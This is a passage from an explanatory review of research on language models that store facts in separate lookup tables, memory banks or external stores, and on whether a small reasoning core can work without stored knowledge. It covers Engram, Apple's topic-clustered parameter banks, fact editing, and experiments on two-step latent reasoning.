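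Cheng and colleagues warn that the model never trained without its table, so switching the table off could disrupt tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore interpret only the two extremes, facts and reading, and the test does not show how much the model's reasoning depends on the table. The two extremes are also not quite comparable, because C3, the reading test on which the model kept 93% of its score, is multiple-choice. Even a badly damaged model would get some C3 answers right by guessing, whereas guessing earns almost nothing on TriviaQA.

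Training with Engram's lookup table raised the TriviaQA score by 1.9 points, but switching the table off after training removed 71% of the score. A model trained without the table would therefore have stored most of the same facts in its experts. Engram adds few new facts and mainly moves existing ones from the experts to the table, where developers can find them in bulk.

The same holds at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model that includes Engram, with 196 billion parameters in the tables. DeepSeek extended the lookup to four tokens and dropped the step that mixes in earlier positions. The rest of the network has 552 billion parameters, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) emptied the tables, and accuracy on PopQA fell by 36.8 points, from 52.4% to under 16%.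 The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong.

They also recorded the gate for individual words. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The table rows for "The" appeared about half a million times in a sample of 115 million tokens, and those for the title at most 15 times. When Chen, Li and colleagues stored the tables at about one bit per number, the model answered Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. Across PopQA, this compression lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points on the most popular quarter. Much of the table's benefit is therefore on rare subjects, although its rows are looked up by ordinary strings of words.

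How much a row contributes also depends on context. The row for "a good" contributed far more in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason". The row's content is the same in both, so the difference comes from the gate.

### Separating rare knowledge by topic

Engram picks its rows by wording, whereas a method that Pouransari and colleagues at Apple first released in October 2025 picks parameters by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters, then split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and so on down to a fourth level with 65,536 clusters. A cluster can have its own block of parameters, which the model adds to its feed-forward layers as extra units. For each question, a small separate program finds the closest cluster at every level, using 64 comparisons in all, and fetches the matching blocks. The rest of the network, called the "anchor", is always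 in use.

If a block at level l has s_l parameters, then

$$\text{fetched}=s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4,\qquad \text{bank}=16s_1+16^2s_2+16^3s_3+16^4s_4$$

In the smallest main experiment, the anchor model had 160 million parameters and fetched about 18 million more for each question, or 1/256 of a bank of 4.6 billion.

Training uses the ordinary signal. Rare facts end up in the deeper blocks because training on other texts overwrites them less there, which is also why memorised text built up in Ghosal and colleagues' memorisation sinks. A block at the third level changes only when the model trains on a document from that block's cluster. This happens about 4,096 times less often than changes to the anchor, and the documents in a cluster cover similar subjects.

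Pouransari and colleagues tested each model with the fetched blocks and with a "generic" block of the same size, used for every question. This comparison separates the effect of choosing blocks by topic from the effect of adding parameters. They averaged scores on seven tests that need specific knowledge, such as TriviaQA, and on six that need mostly common knowledge or reading.

| Anchor | Specific: generic block | Specific: fetched blocks | Common: generic block | Common: fetched blocks |
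|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35.7 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| 410 million | 41.8 | 45.9 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 51.3 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

Fetching by topic added about 4 points on specific knowledge and almost nothing on common knowledge. The gain was larger on a task made up only of rare facts, giving the atomic numbers of the elements. For the elements that web pages mention least, the plain 1.4-billion-parameter model was right 17% of the time, and the version with fetched blocks was right 83% of the time. With the 410-million-parameter anchor, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut accuracy over all elements from 70% to 20%.

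Moving rare facts out of the model may also help what remains. A 410-million-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens without a bank scored 53.2 on the common-knowledge tests, compared with 55.5 for the anchor and its generic block. But the generic block added 12% more parameters, and Pouransari and colleagues call this result preliminary. Their common-knowledge tests include no long chains of reasoning, and the researchers leave improvements to the anchor's reasoning for later work.

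They also compared the bank with text retrieval. On specific knowledge, the plain 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 46.9, the same model with retrieved Wikipedia passages scored 49.2, and the model with fetched blocks scored 52.4. Retrieval increased computation by 70% and the blocks by about 10%. As with *Co-LMLM*, the comparison is somewhat unfair to retrieval, because the plain model had never trained with retrieved passages. In the 410-million-parameter model, retrieval and blocks together did slightly better than either alone.

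### Filling a memory from another model

A table that starts from random numbers needs a lot of training. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) fills most of the table in advance. The method runs a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, once over the three million most common sequences of two to four tokens and saves its internal state at the end of each as a vector. The smaller model then looks up the longest sequence that matches the current text. The saved vectors stay frozen, and the smaller model learns only how to translate and gate them. If no sequence matches, it uses a small Engram table. Building one set of vectors takes about three hours on a single graphics processor.

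| Average of nine tests | Experts only | Engram | Memory Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion trainable parameters | 51.95 | 52.43 | 53.86 |
| 0.92 billion trainable parameters | 45.62 | 45.03 | 46.98 |

Engram did worse than experts alone in the smaller setting. Cheng, Guan and colleagues suspect that too many phrases shared each row. The whole deficit comes from BoolQ, a yes-or-no test on which Engram scored 47.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Engram was slightly ahead on the other eight tests, so this is weak evidence that it fails in small models.

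The gain from grafting is more consistent, but the comparison matches only trainable parameters. The grafted model also had about 12 billion frozen parameters, taken from a model that had been trained far more. The benefit also depended on the source model, since vectors from GLM-4.7-Flash raised the smaller model's average to only 45.83. Many of those vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, which makes phrases hard to tell apart. Cheng, Guan and colleagues did not compare grafting with distillation, the usual way of training a small model on a large one's outputs, because of distillation's cost.

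*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a kNN-LM instead. It trains a separate feed-forward network to predict the probabilities that the nearest-neighbour search would have returned, then mixes these with the language model's own, as a kNN-LM does. A store for 5 billion tokens would take 40 terabytes, while the network has a billion parameters and takes 4 gigabytes. It starts answering 5.6 times as fast as the kNN-LM, and with Mistral 7B it improved accuracy on five sets of questions by a relative 12.3%. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a network could retain less than one bit for each token in the store, so it must keep the general pattern of the neighbours and lose most of the individual entries. Because it also uses all its parameters for every token, this separate memory isn't really a lookup table.

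Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Memory3*, put a form of storage between parameters and text. Their system runs each reference text through the model in advance and saves a reduced set of the keys and values that attention computes for it. When the text becomes relevant, the model attends to these directly and doesn't have to read it again. Yang and colleagues choose where to keep each piece of knowledge by minimising

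$$\text{cost}=\text{write}+n\times\text{read}$$

where n is the number of times the model will use it. Plain text costs nothing to write but a lot to read, and parameters are the reverse. For their model, with 2.4 billion parameters, they calculate that saved keys and values are cheapest for anything used between about 0.5 and 13,400 times. Only very common knowledge would then belong in the parameters. They report that the model beat much larger ones, but caution that their results may not be comparable with those of the leading models.

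### Changing entries that nobody can read

A row in Engram's table is a list of numbers with no source attached. No one can tell from it which phrases use it or what it contributes to the answer. A developer can't look up a person's date of birth and correct it, as they could in a readable store. *Memory3* is a partial exception, since each saved set of keys and values comes from a known text. In Apple's bank, a developer can block or delete a cluster's parameters, but the model then loses everything else it learned from that cluster.

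Developers can still change facts by calculation, but *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult. Each row's address is a string of words, and the same fact can be worded in many ways, so a question about "the employer of Alex" and one about "the lab that hired Alex" lead to different rows. The rows for common phrases also affect unrelated answers.

Their method first has the model write several versions of the question. It then finds what change to the retrieved material would make the model give the new answer to all of them. Finally, it spreads that change over the rows:

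$$\min_{u}\;\sum_{p}\Big\lVert\sum_{j\in G_p}u_j-b_p\Big\rVert^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

Here u_j is the change to the vector for phrase j, G_p is the set of phrases looked up in wording p, and b_p is the change needed for wording p. The penalty λ_j is higher for short or common phrases, which many other texts use.

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 such edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, an open model with a phrase table, without changing the rest of the network. The edited model gave the new answer to 99.5% of the original questions and 97.0% of rewordings it had not seen. Its score on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 85.2%. Training only the rows behind the original wording worked on 99.0% of the original questions but only 59.1% of the rewordings. Even with the full method, about 2% of rewordings reached none of the changed rows, and these caused half of the failures.

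People can edit the entries, but only by running an optimisation and then testing its effects. Deleting a fact is harder still, because clearing the rows behind it can't guarantee that the model has lost it. With its tables empty, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could still answer some PopQA questions. A few of those answers may be lucky guesses, but the rest must come from facts stored elsewhere in the network.

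## Whether reasoning can do without stored knowledge

Keeping facts in a separate store makes them easier to trace and edit, even if it doesn't improve the network's reasoning. Some researchers argue that a network holding little knowledge would reason better, because stored knowledge interferes with reasoning.

### Learning to reason before learning facts

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, think that reasoning acquired through ordinary pretraining stays tied to familiar content. A model that predicts the next token can lower its loss by learning which tokens tend to occur together, without learning the procedure behind them. For example, from sums such as 5 + 3 = 8, it can learn that an equals sign follows the second number, which doesn't help it add.

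The first experiments tested whether models could use simple algorithms in unfamiliar programming languages. Brainf\*\*k has only eight commands, which work on a tape of numbers. A Befunge program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in any direction. The prompt contained the complete rules and examples with explanations. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in steps, wrote correct Brainf\*\*k programs 95% of the time for copying five characters and 64% to 71% of the time for printing two-letter words. None of the other five models exceeded 13% on either task. No model exceeded 1% at sorting five items, and in Befunge none exceeded 2% at computing factorials or Fibonacci numbers.

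These tasks are easy in Python, so Han and colleagues conclude that the models' grasp of the algorithms doesn't transfer. But sorting in a language with eight commands is much harder than sorting in Python, for people as well, and the test has no human scores. o1 also began with ordinary pretraining, so its lead over the other models suggests that later training can reduce models' dependence on familiar content.

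Their next experiment used the game of Go on a small board. One program learned from rewards alone. Others first imitated the games of 100 top players and then trained on rewards, with a penalty for moving away from what they had imitated:

$$\text{objective}=\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

Here π is the program's current set of move probabilities, π₀ is the set it had after imitation, KL measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward-only program won 66% of its games against a program with β = 0.1 and 92% against one with β = 0.5. It won every game against a program that had only imitated.

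The penalty may account for most of this handicap. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same strength. They reply that developers of language models can't drop it, because the model then learns to write gibberish that earns high rewards.

A third experiment used Qwen 1.5B, a small open language model. The model had to pick the vector at right angles to a given one, meaning the products of their matching entries add up to zero. For (−2, −1, 0), the right choice was (0, 0, 2).

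| Further training | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% |
| Rewards only | 94% | 93% |
| Imitation of bare answers, then rewards | 100% | 80% |

The model trained to imitate bare answers stopped writing out its reasoning, so the reward training had no written steps to improve. This is good evidence that training on answers without reasoning can damage reasoning. The best model in the table had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the result isn't evidence that a model can reason without first training on a wide range of text.

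Han and colleagues propose replacing that pretraining with reward-based training from scratch. Language is a poor starting point because a model choosing from 40,000 tokens has about a 1 in 10⁴⁶ chance of randomly producing a particular ten-token answer. With a vocabulary of 20 symbols, the chance is about 1 in 10¹³, and simpler tasks have shorter answers. Han and colleagues would therefore start with artificial tasks that use few symbols, gradually make them harder, and then fit new input and output layers for language around the trained middle layers.

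Han and colleagues propose storing facts in an external memory. The reasoning network would learn through rewards when to read from and write to this memory. It would see only a short stretch of text at a time, which would give it fewer accidental patterns to exploit. None of their experiments includes the memory, and they leave open which artificial tasks would produce reasoning that carries over to language.

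### Karpathy's cognitive core

Karpathy has a similar goal but a different starting point. In the interview with Patel, he argued that people's poor memory is an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns, while language models are distracted by everything they have memorised. He suspects this distraction is why AI agents do badly in situations unlike anything on the internet. With less memory, he said, models would have to look facts up and keep only "the algorithms for thought".

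Karpathy guessed that in 20 years a core of a billion parameters could be enough for a productive conversation. He said current models are larger because so much internet text is rubbish, and most of their parameters do "memory work instead of cognitive work". He would use capable models to filter the training text down to its useful parts, and would probably train the small model on a larger model's outputs.

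Making the core small wouldn't by itself remove all its facts. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion parameters could hold about a seventh of the knowledge that Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Karpathy would remove only the esoteric facts. When Patel suggested an even smaller core, Karpathy answered that a model needs some basic knowledge, because if it looks everything up "you can't think in your head".

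His claim that memory distracts a model is an intuition. Engram scored higher on reasoning after a table took over storing familiar phrases, which is consistent with the claim, but that experiment moved stored material within the model without reducing the total amount.

### A small model that is better at mathematics than at general knowledge

*HRM-Text* is the closest so far to a trained core. It has a billion parameters in two modules and passes each text through them repeatedly, updating one module three times for every update of the other. This takes about four times as much computation as a single pass. The developers trained it only on pairs of instructions and responses, and computed the loss only on the responses. Training used 40 billion different tokens, some more than once, and cost about $1,500.

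| Model | Training tokens | MMLU (many subjects) | GSM8K (word problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text, 1 billion parameters | 0.06 trillion | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9 trillion | 58.0 | 77.7 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 36 trillion | 64.5 | 53.0 | 34.2 |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 7 trillion | 67.4 | 78.9 | 22.4 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 6 trillion | 65.8 | 75.5 | 40.0 |

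HRM-Text came first on both mathematics tests and fourth on MMLU among the seven models its developers compared. They infer that a compact model can learn to reason without memorising as many facts as models usually do.

The training data weaken that inference. They included several collections of mathematics problems with solutions, and answers from reasoning models with the long chains of thought removed. In standard pretraining, by contrast, most tokens come from web text unrelated to such problems. The developers looked for training text that shared runs of 13 or 20 tokens with the test questions and found no significant effect on the mathematics scores. That check rules out copied questions as an explanation for the scores, but not extensive practice on similar ones.

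The data also contained plenty of knowledge. Before sampling, the pool held about 22 billion tokens of rewritten Wikipedia material, more than all its mathematics, symbolic and reasoning collections combined. The model scored 60.7 on MMLU, which it could hardly have done without knowledge, and the developers didn't test it on obscure facts.

The HRM-Text project also trained an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters on the same data, with the same objective and the same amount of computation. The transformer scored 53.2 on MMLU, 75.1 on GSM8K and 48.4 on MATH. HRM-Text's recurrent design added 7.6, 9.5 and 7.8 points. If the design had improved reasoning alone, the MMLU score should have risen much less than the mathematics scores, although some MMLU questions also require reasoning. HRM-Text shows that good results in mathematics need far less text than developers usually use, but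 these scores don't show that its reasoning is separate from its knowledge.

### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Critics of separation point to questions that require combining two facts. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. If it answers immediately, both steps must happen inside the network. Facts stored in the parameters are available throughout that computation, whereas a model with an external store may have to interrupt it to retrieve them.

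Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The training data included every fact on its own, plus many two-step conclusions drawn from 95% of the facts. The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then it got at most 9.2% of new conclusions right. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right, an example of grokking.

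Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each strategy has to store. In this run, the 95% group had 38,000 facts and 7.2 training conclusions per fact, so memorising every fact and conclusion takes about 312,000 items. Chaining the facts takes at most 76,000, because the network needs no more than two copies of each fact, one in its early layers to identify the linking entity and one in its later layers to look up the next fact.

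The later layers never acquired copies of the 5% of facts that appeared in training only on their own, and accuracy on conclusions from those facts stayed at zero even after two million steps. So a model can store facts in its parameters and still be unable to combine them. The same architecture did learn to compare two such facts, such as the ages of two people to decide who is older, because it can look up both in parallel in the early layers.

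Wang and colleagues also built a harder comparison task, which gives the best argument for parametric knowledge. For example, the records might not include Ann's or Cat's age, but show that Ann is older than Bob, Bob is 40, Dan is 30, and Dan is older than Cat. It follows that Ann is older than Cat, but a model has to find Bob and Dan among thousands of records. A transformer trained on the records got 99.3% of such questions right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the records in their prompts, scored between 11.3% and 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The trained transformer had worked out most of the missing values during training, so it only had to compare them.

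The two commercial models date from 2024, and the transformer had trained only on this task. A short program could also solve the task by searching the records. But the experiment shows that training can combine thousands of facts into conclusions that nobody wrote down, so a store of the original records wouldn't contain them. Wang and colleagues regard parameters and external memory as complementary.

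*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examined a transformer that reuses the same parameters in different layers, which should make stored facts available at both steps of reasoning. It found that long training mostly connects memorised facts to a reasoning path the model already has. The resulting skill transferred less well than expected to new facts, which are what an external store would supply.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four full-sized language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, about fictional marriages and birthplaces. The models recalled each fact, and they answered well when asked for the birthplace of someone's spouse if they could first write down who the spouse was. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Forcing Llama to store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces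 didn't improve its immediate answers.

Llama could sometimes answer immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was new. For example, after learning a fictional person's favourite programming language, it correctly named the language's creator about 20% of the time. It recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the language's creator, learned in pretraining, about 65% of the time. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network represents a name differently when giving it as an answer than when using it to look something up.

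Tests that use real facts can overstate a model's ability to combine them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" only because that country often appeared with her name in its training data. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

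Newer models chain known facts better, so the weakness found in 2024 is not a fixed limit of language models. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, uses questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Without writing out steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

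Models can also struggle to reason when the prompt supplies the facts. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested models pretrained on a trillion tokens, with no further training. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said which other people were born in the same years. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, the 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning early in pretraining.

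Both kinds of system therefore struggle to chain facts in a single pass, and the remedy for both is to write out the steps. A model can look up the performer of "Imagine", read "John Lennon", and then look up Lennon's wife, so that each step needs only one fact. This takes longer, and the model must also reliably read what it fetches. Allen-Zhu found that linear models, which replace attention with a running summary that takes less compute, matched transformers on standard benchmarks but often failed to find a birth year in 500 tokens of text. Linear models would be a poor choice for a core that depends on an outside store.

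### Recognising what to look up

A store is useful only if the model searches it for the right thing, and a question often doesn't name the knowledge needed to answer it. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) used the wording of each question to search CompactDS, the large text store that had improved other models' scores. Models trained to reason at length often gained nothing from the passages or did worse. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 58.6% to 38.8%. With passages from a Google search instead, it rose to 76.7%, so the result depended heavily on what the search returned.

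GPT-5.2 then wrote a short paragraph of relevant facts for each question, without the answer or any intermediate results. These paragraphs raised the average scores of three reasoning models by between 1.9 and 8.9 percentage points, so the models could evidently use relevant facts when given them. But choosing those facts took an understanding of the problem, which GPT-5.2 supplied. A small reasoning core with a search engine would have to choose them itself.

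Models that wrote their own search queries did better than models that searched with the original question, but they still made mistakes. One model copied particular numbers from the question into its query, which brought back irrelevant material. In a physics problem about stars, the search found the right law of radiation but nothing about how it applied to the stars in the question. *Co-LMLM* sometimes failed to start a lookup even though its store held the answer.

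Developers can deal with this problem in two ways. They can make lookups automatic, as Engram does for every phrase and Apple's memory bank does for every question, so that they don't depend on the core detecting a gap in its knowledge. They can also keep broad knowledge in the core and move only the details to a separate memory. A model that has learned what a half-life is can then look up the half-life of a particular drug. Automatic lookups work best when the wording or topic of a question indicates what knowledge is needed. If the solution comes from another field, the model has to make the connection itself, which requires some existing knowledge of that field.

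### Methods and concepts are also knowledge

The remaining objection is that knowledge may be hard to separate from reasoning. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, points out that people learn a technique from concrete examples, and that removing the examples might remove the technique too. Goedecke adds that larger models seem to form broader concepts, such as "pet" as well as "dog", so good reasoning may need many parameters even if none of them holds trivia. The boundary is already in doubt for arithmetic, which the curvature edit impaired along with factual recall.

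Han and colleagues raise the same problem with an unfinished sentence about a man who pours unbearably hot coffee into something. Most people would complete it with a porcelain cup rather than a metal one, but it is unclear whether they remember what people usually do or work out that metal would burn his hand. Han and colleagues answer that a system may store conclusions it has reached many times, as long as it can still reason without them.

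If methods are knowledge, they can also be stored outside the network. Wu, Sachan and colleagues built a store of 32 million entries by breaking a reasoning model's solutions into general subquestions and having another model write a short procedure for each subquestion. When a model starts on a new problem, the system has it write a search query, finds matching procedures and inserts each into a separate set of attempts. It then keeps the shorter attempts, since long ones tend to indicate uncertainty.

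One AIME question asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The search of the store returned a routine step, a general method for converting a number from any base, which turns the two numbers into b + 7 and 9b + 7. The model still had to derive the step that solves the problem, which is that 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56. The possible values of b are therefore 21 and 49, which add up to 70.

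The system raised average accuracy from 50.0% to 58.0% across three models and six tests in mathematics, science and programming. A version that made the same number of attempts and kept the shorter ones, but retrieved nothing, reached 53.3%, so the retrieved procedures account for 4.7 of the 8 points gained. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, paragraphs about how to approach a problem also helped more on average than paragraphs of facts, though only by 1 to 3 points for the reasoning models.

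The benefit mostly disappeared in a model that had probably already trained on similar solutions. Both models in this table derive from Llama 3.1 8B, and all four rows use the same number of attempts:

| Model | Procedures retrieved? | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | no | 54.8 | 44.7 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | yes | 57.5 | 46.1 | 31.0 |
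| Nemotron Nano, probably trained on similar solutions | no | 69.2 | 54.8 | 39.6 |
| Nemotron Nano, probably trained on similar solutions | yes | 70.8 | 53.4 | 39.5 |

Retrieval raised Nemotron Nano's score on the AIME, which has 30 problems, by 1.6 points and didn't improve its scores on the other tests. Nemotron Nano without retrieval did much better than the other model with retrieval. This suggests that methods are more useful in a model's parameters than in a store. However, the comparison isn't controlled. Nvidia hasn't fully disclosed how it trained Nemotron Nano, and the store covered only about a tenth of the original collection.

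### What a chemistry question requires

Wu, Sachan and colleagues call the distinction between facts and procedures "functional rather than absolute", since a procedure can include both a formula and instructions for using it. The two can depend closely on each other, as in this chemistry question. One litre of solution contains 0.10 moles of acetic acid and 0.20 moles of sodium acetate. What is its pH after adding 0.05 moles of hydrochloric acid without changing the volume?

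The usual formula is

$$\mathrm{pH}=\mathrm{p}K_a+\log_{10}\frac{[\text{acetate}]}{[\text{acetic acid}]}$$

where pKₐ measures the strength of the acid and is about 4.76 for acetic acid. The hydrochloric acid turns 0.05 moles of acetate into acetic acid, leaving 0.15 moles of each. The ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the pH is 4.76. A model that put the original amounts into the formula would get 5.06.

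| What the answer needs | Could the model fetch it? |
|---|---|
| The pKₐ of acetic acid | Yes, and the question names the substance |
| The formula | Yes, if the model recognises the mixture as a buffer, a solution that resists changes in pH |
| The rule that a strong acid converts acetate first | Yes, if the model suspects that the added acid changes the amounts |
| The meaning of "mole", "acid" and "logarithm" | Only if it understands the words in the definitions |
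| A sense of when the formula stops applying | Partly, as a warning attached to the formula |

The last row matters when 0.30 moles of hydrochloric acid are added. The acid uses up all the acetate, leaving 0.10 moles of hydrochloric acid and a pH of about 1. Subtracting mechanically would give a negative amount of acetate, which has no logarithm. A model that understands what the formula describes can identify why the formula fails and switch to another method.

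The pKₐ is easy to store outside the network because the question identifies it directly and little else depends on it. The concept of an acid is much harder to move out, because the model needs it to read the question, write a search query and understand the retrieved entry. Looking up a definition would still require understanding the words in it, so some concepts have to be in the parameters from the start. The formula could be stored in either place, and the better choice probably depends on how often the model needs it.

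### Which kinds of separation the objections damage

The two-step experiments are evidence against a system that must answer immediately using facts from an outside store, but only weak evidence against one that writes out its steps and looks up a fact at each step. Wang and colleagues' comparison task is a problem even for the second system when an answer depends on thousands of facts together and the store contains only the original facts.

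A reasoning core needs some knowledge of the world to recognise what to look up. Karpathy's version meets this requirement because it retains basic general knowledge and omits only esoteric facts.

The unclear boundary between facts and methods is most damaging to plans that divide everything a model learns into knowledge and reasoning. It makes Han and colleagues' proposal harder to carry out, because a network trained on artificial symbols would still have to learn many concepts before it could use its memory. The results with Nemotron Nano also weaken the case for moving common methods into a store. The three objections do little harm to a design that moves rare, specific facts out of the network and leaves concepts and common methods in its parameters.
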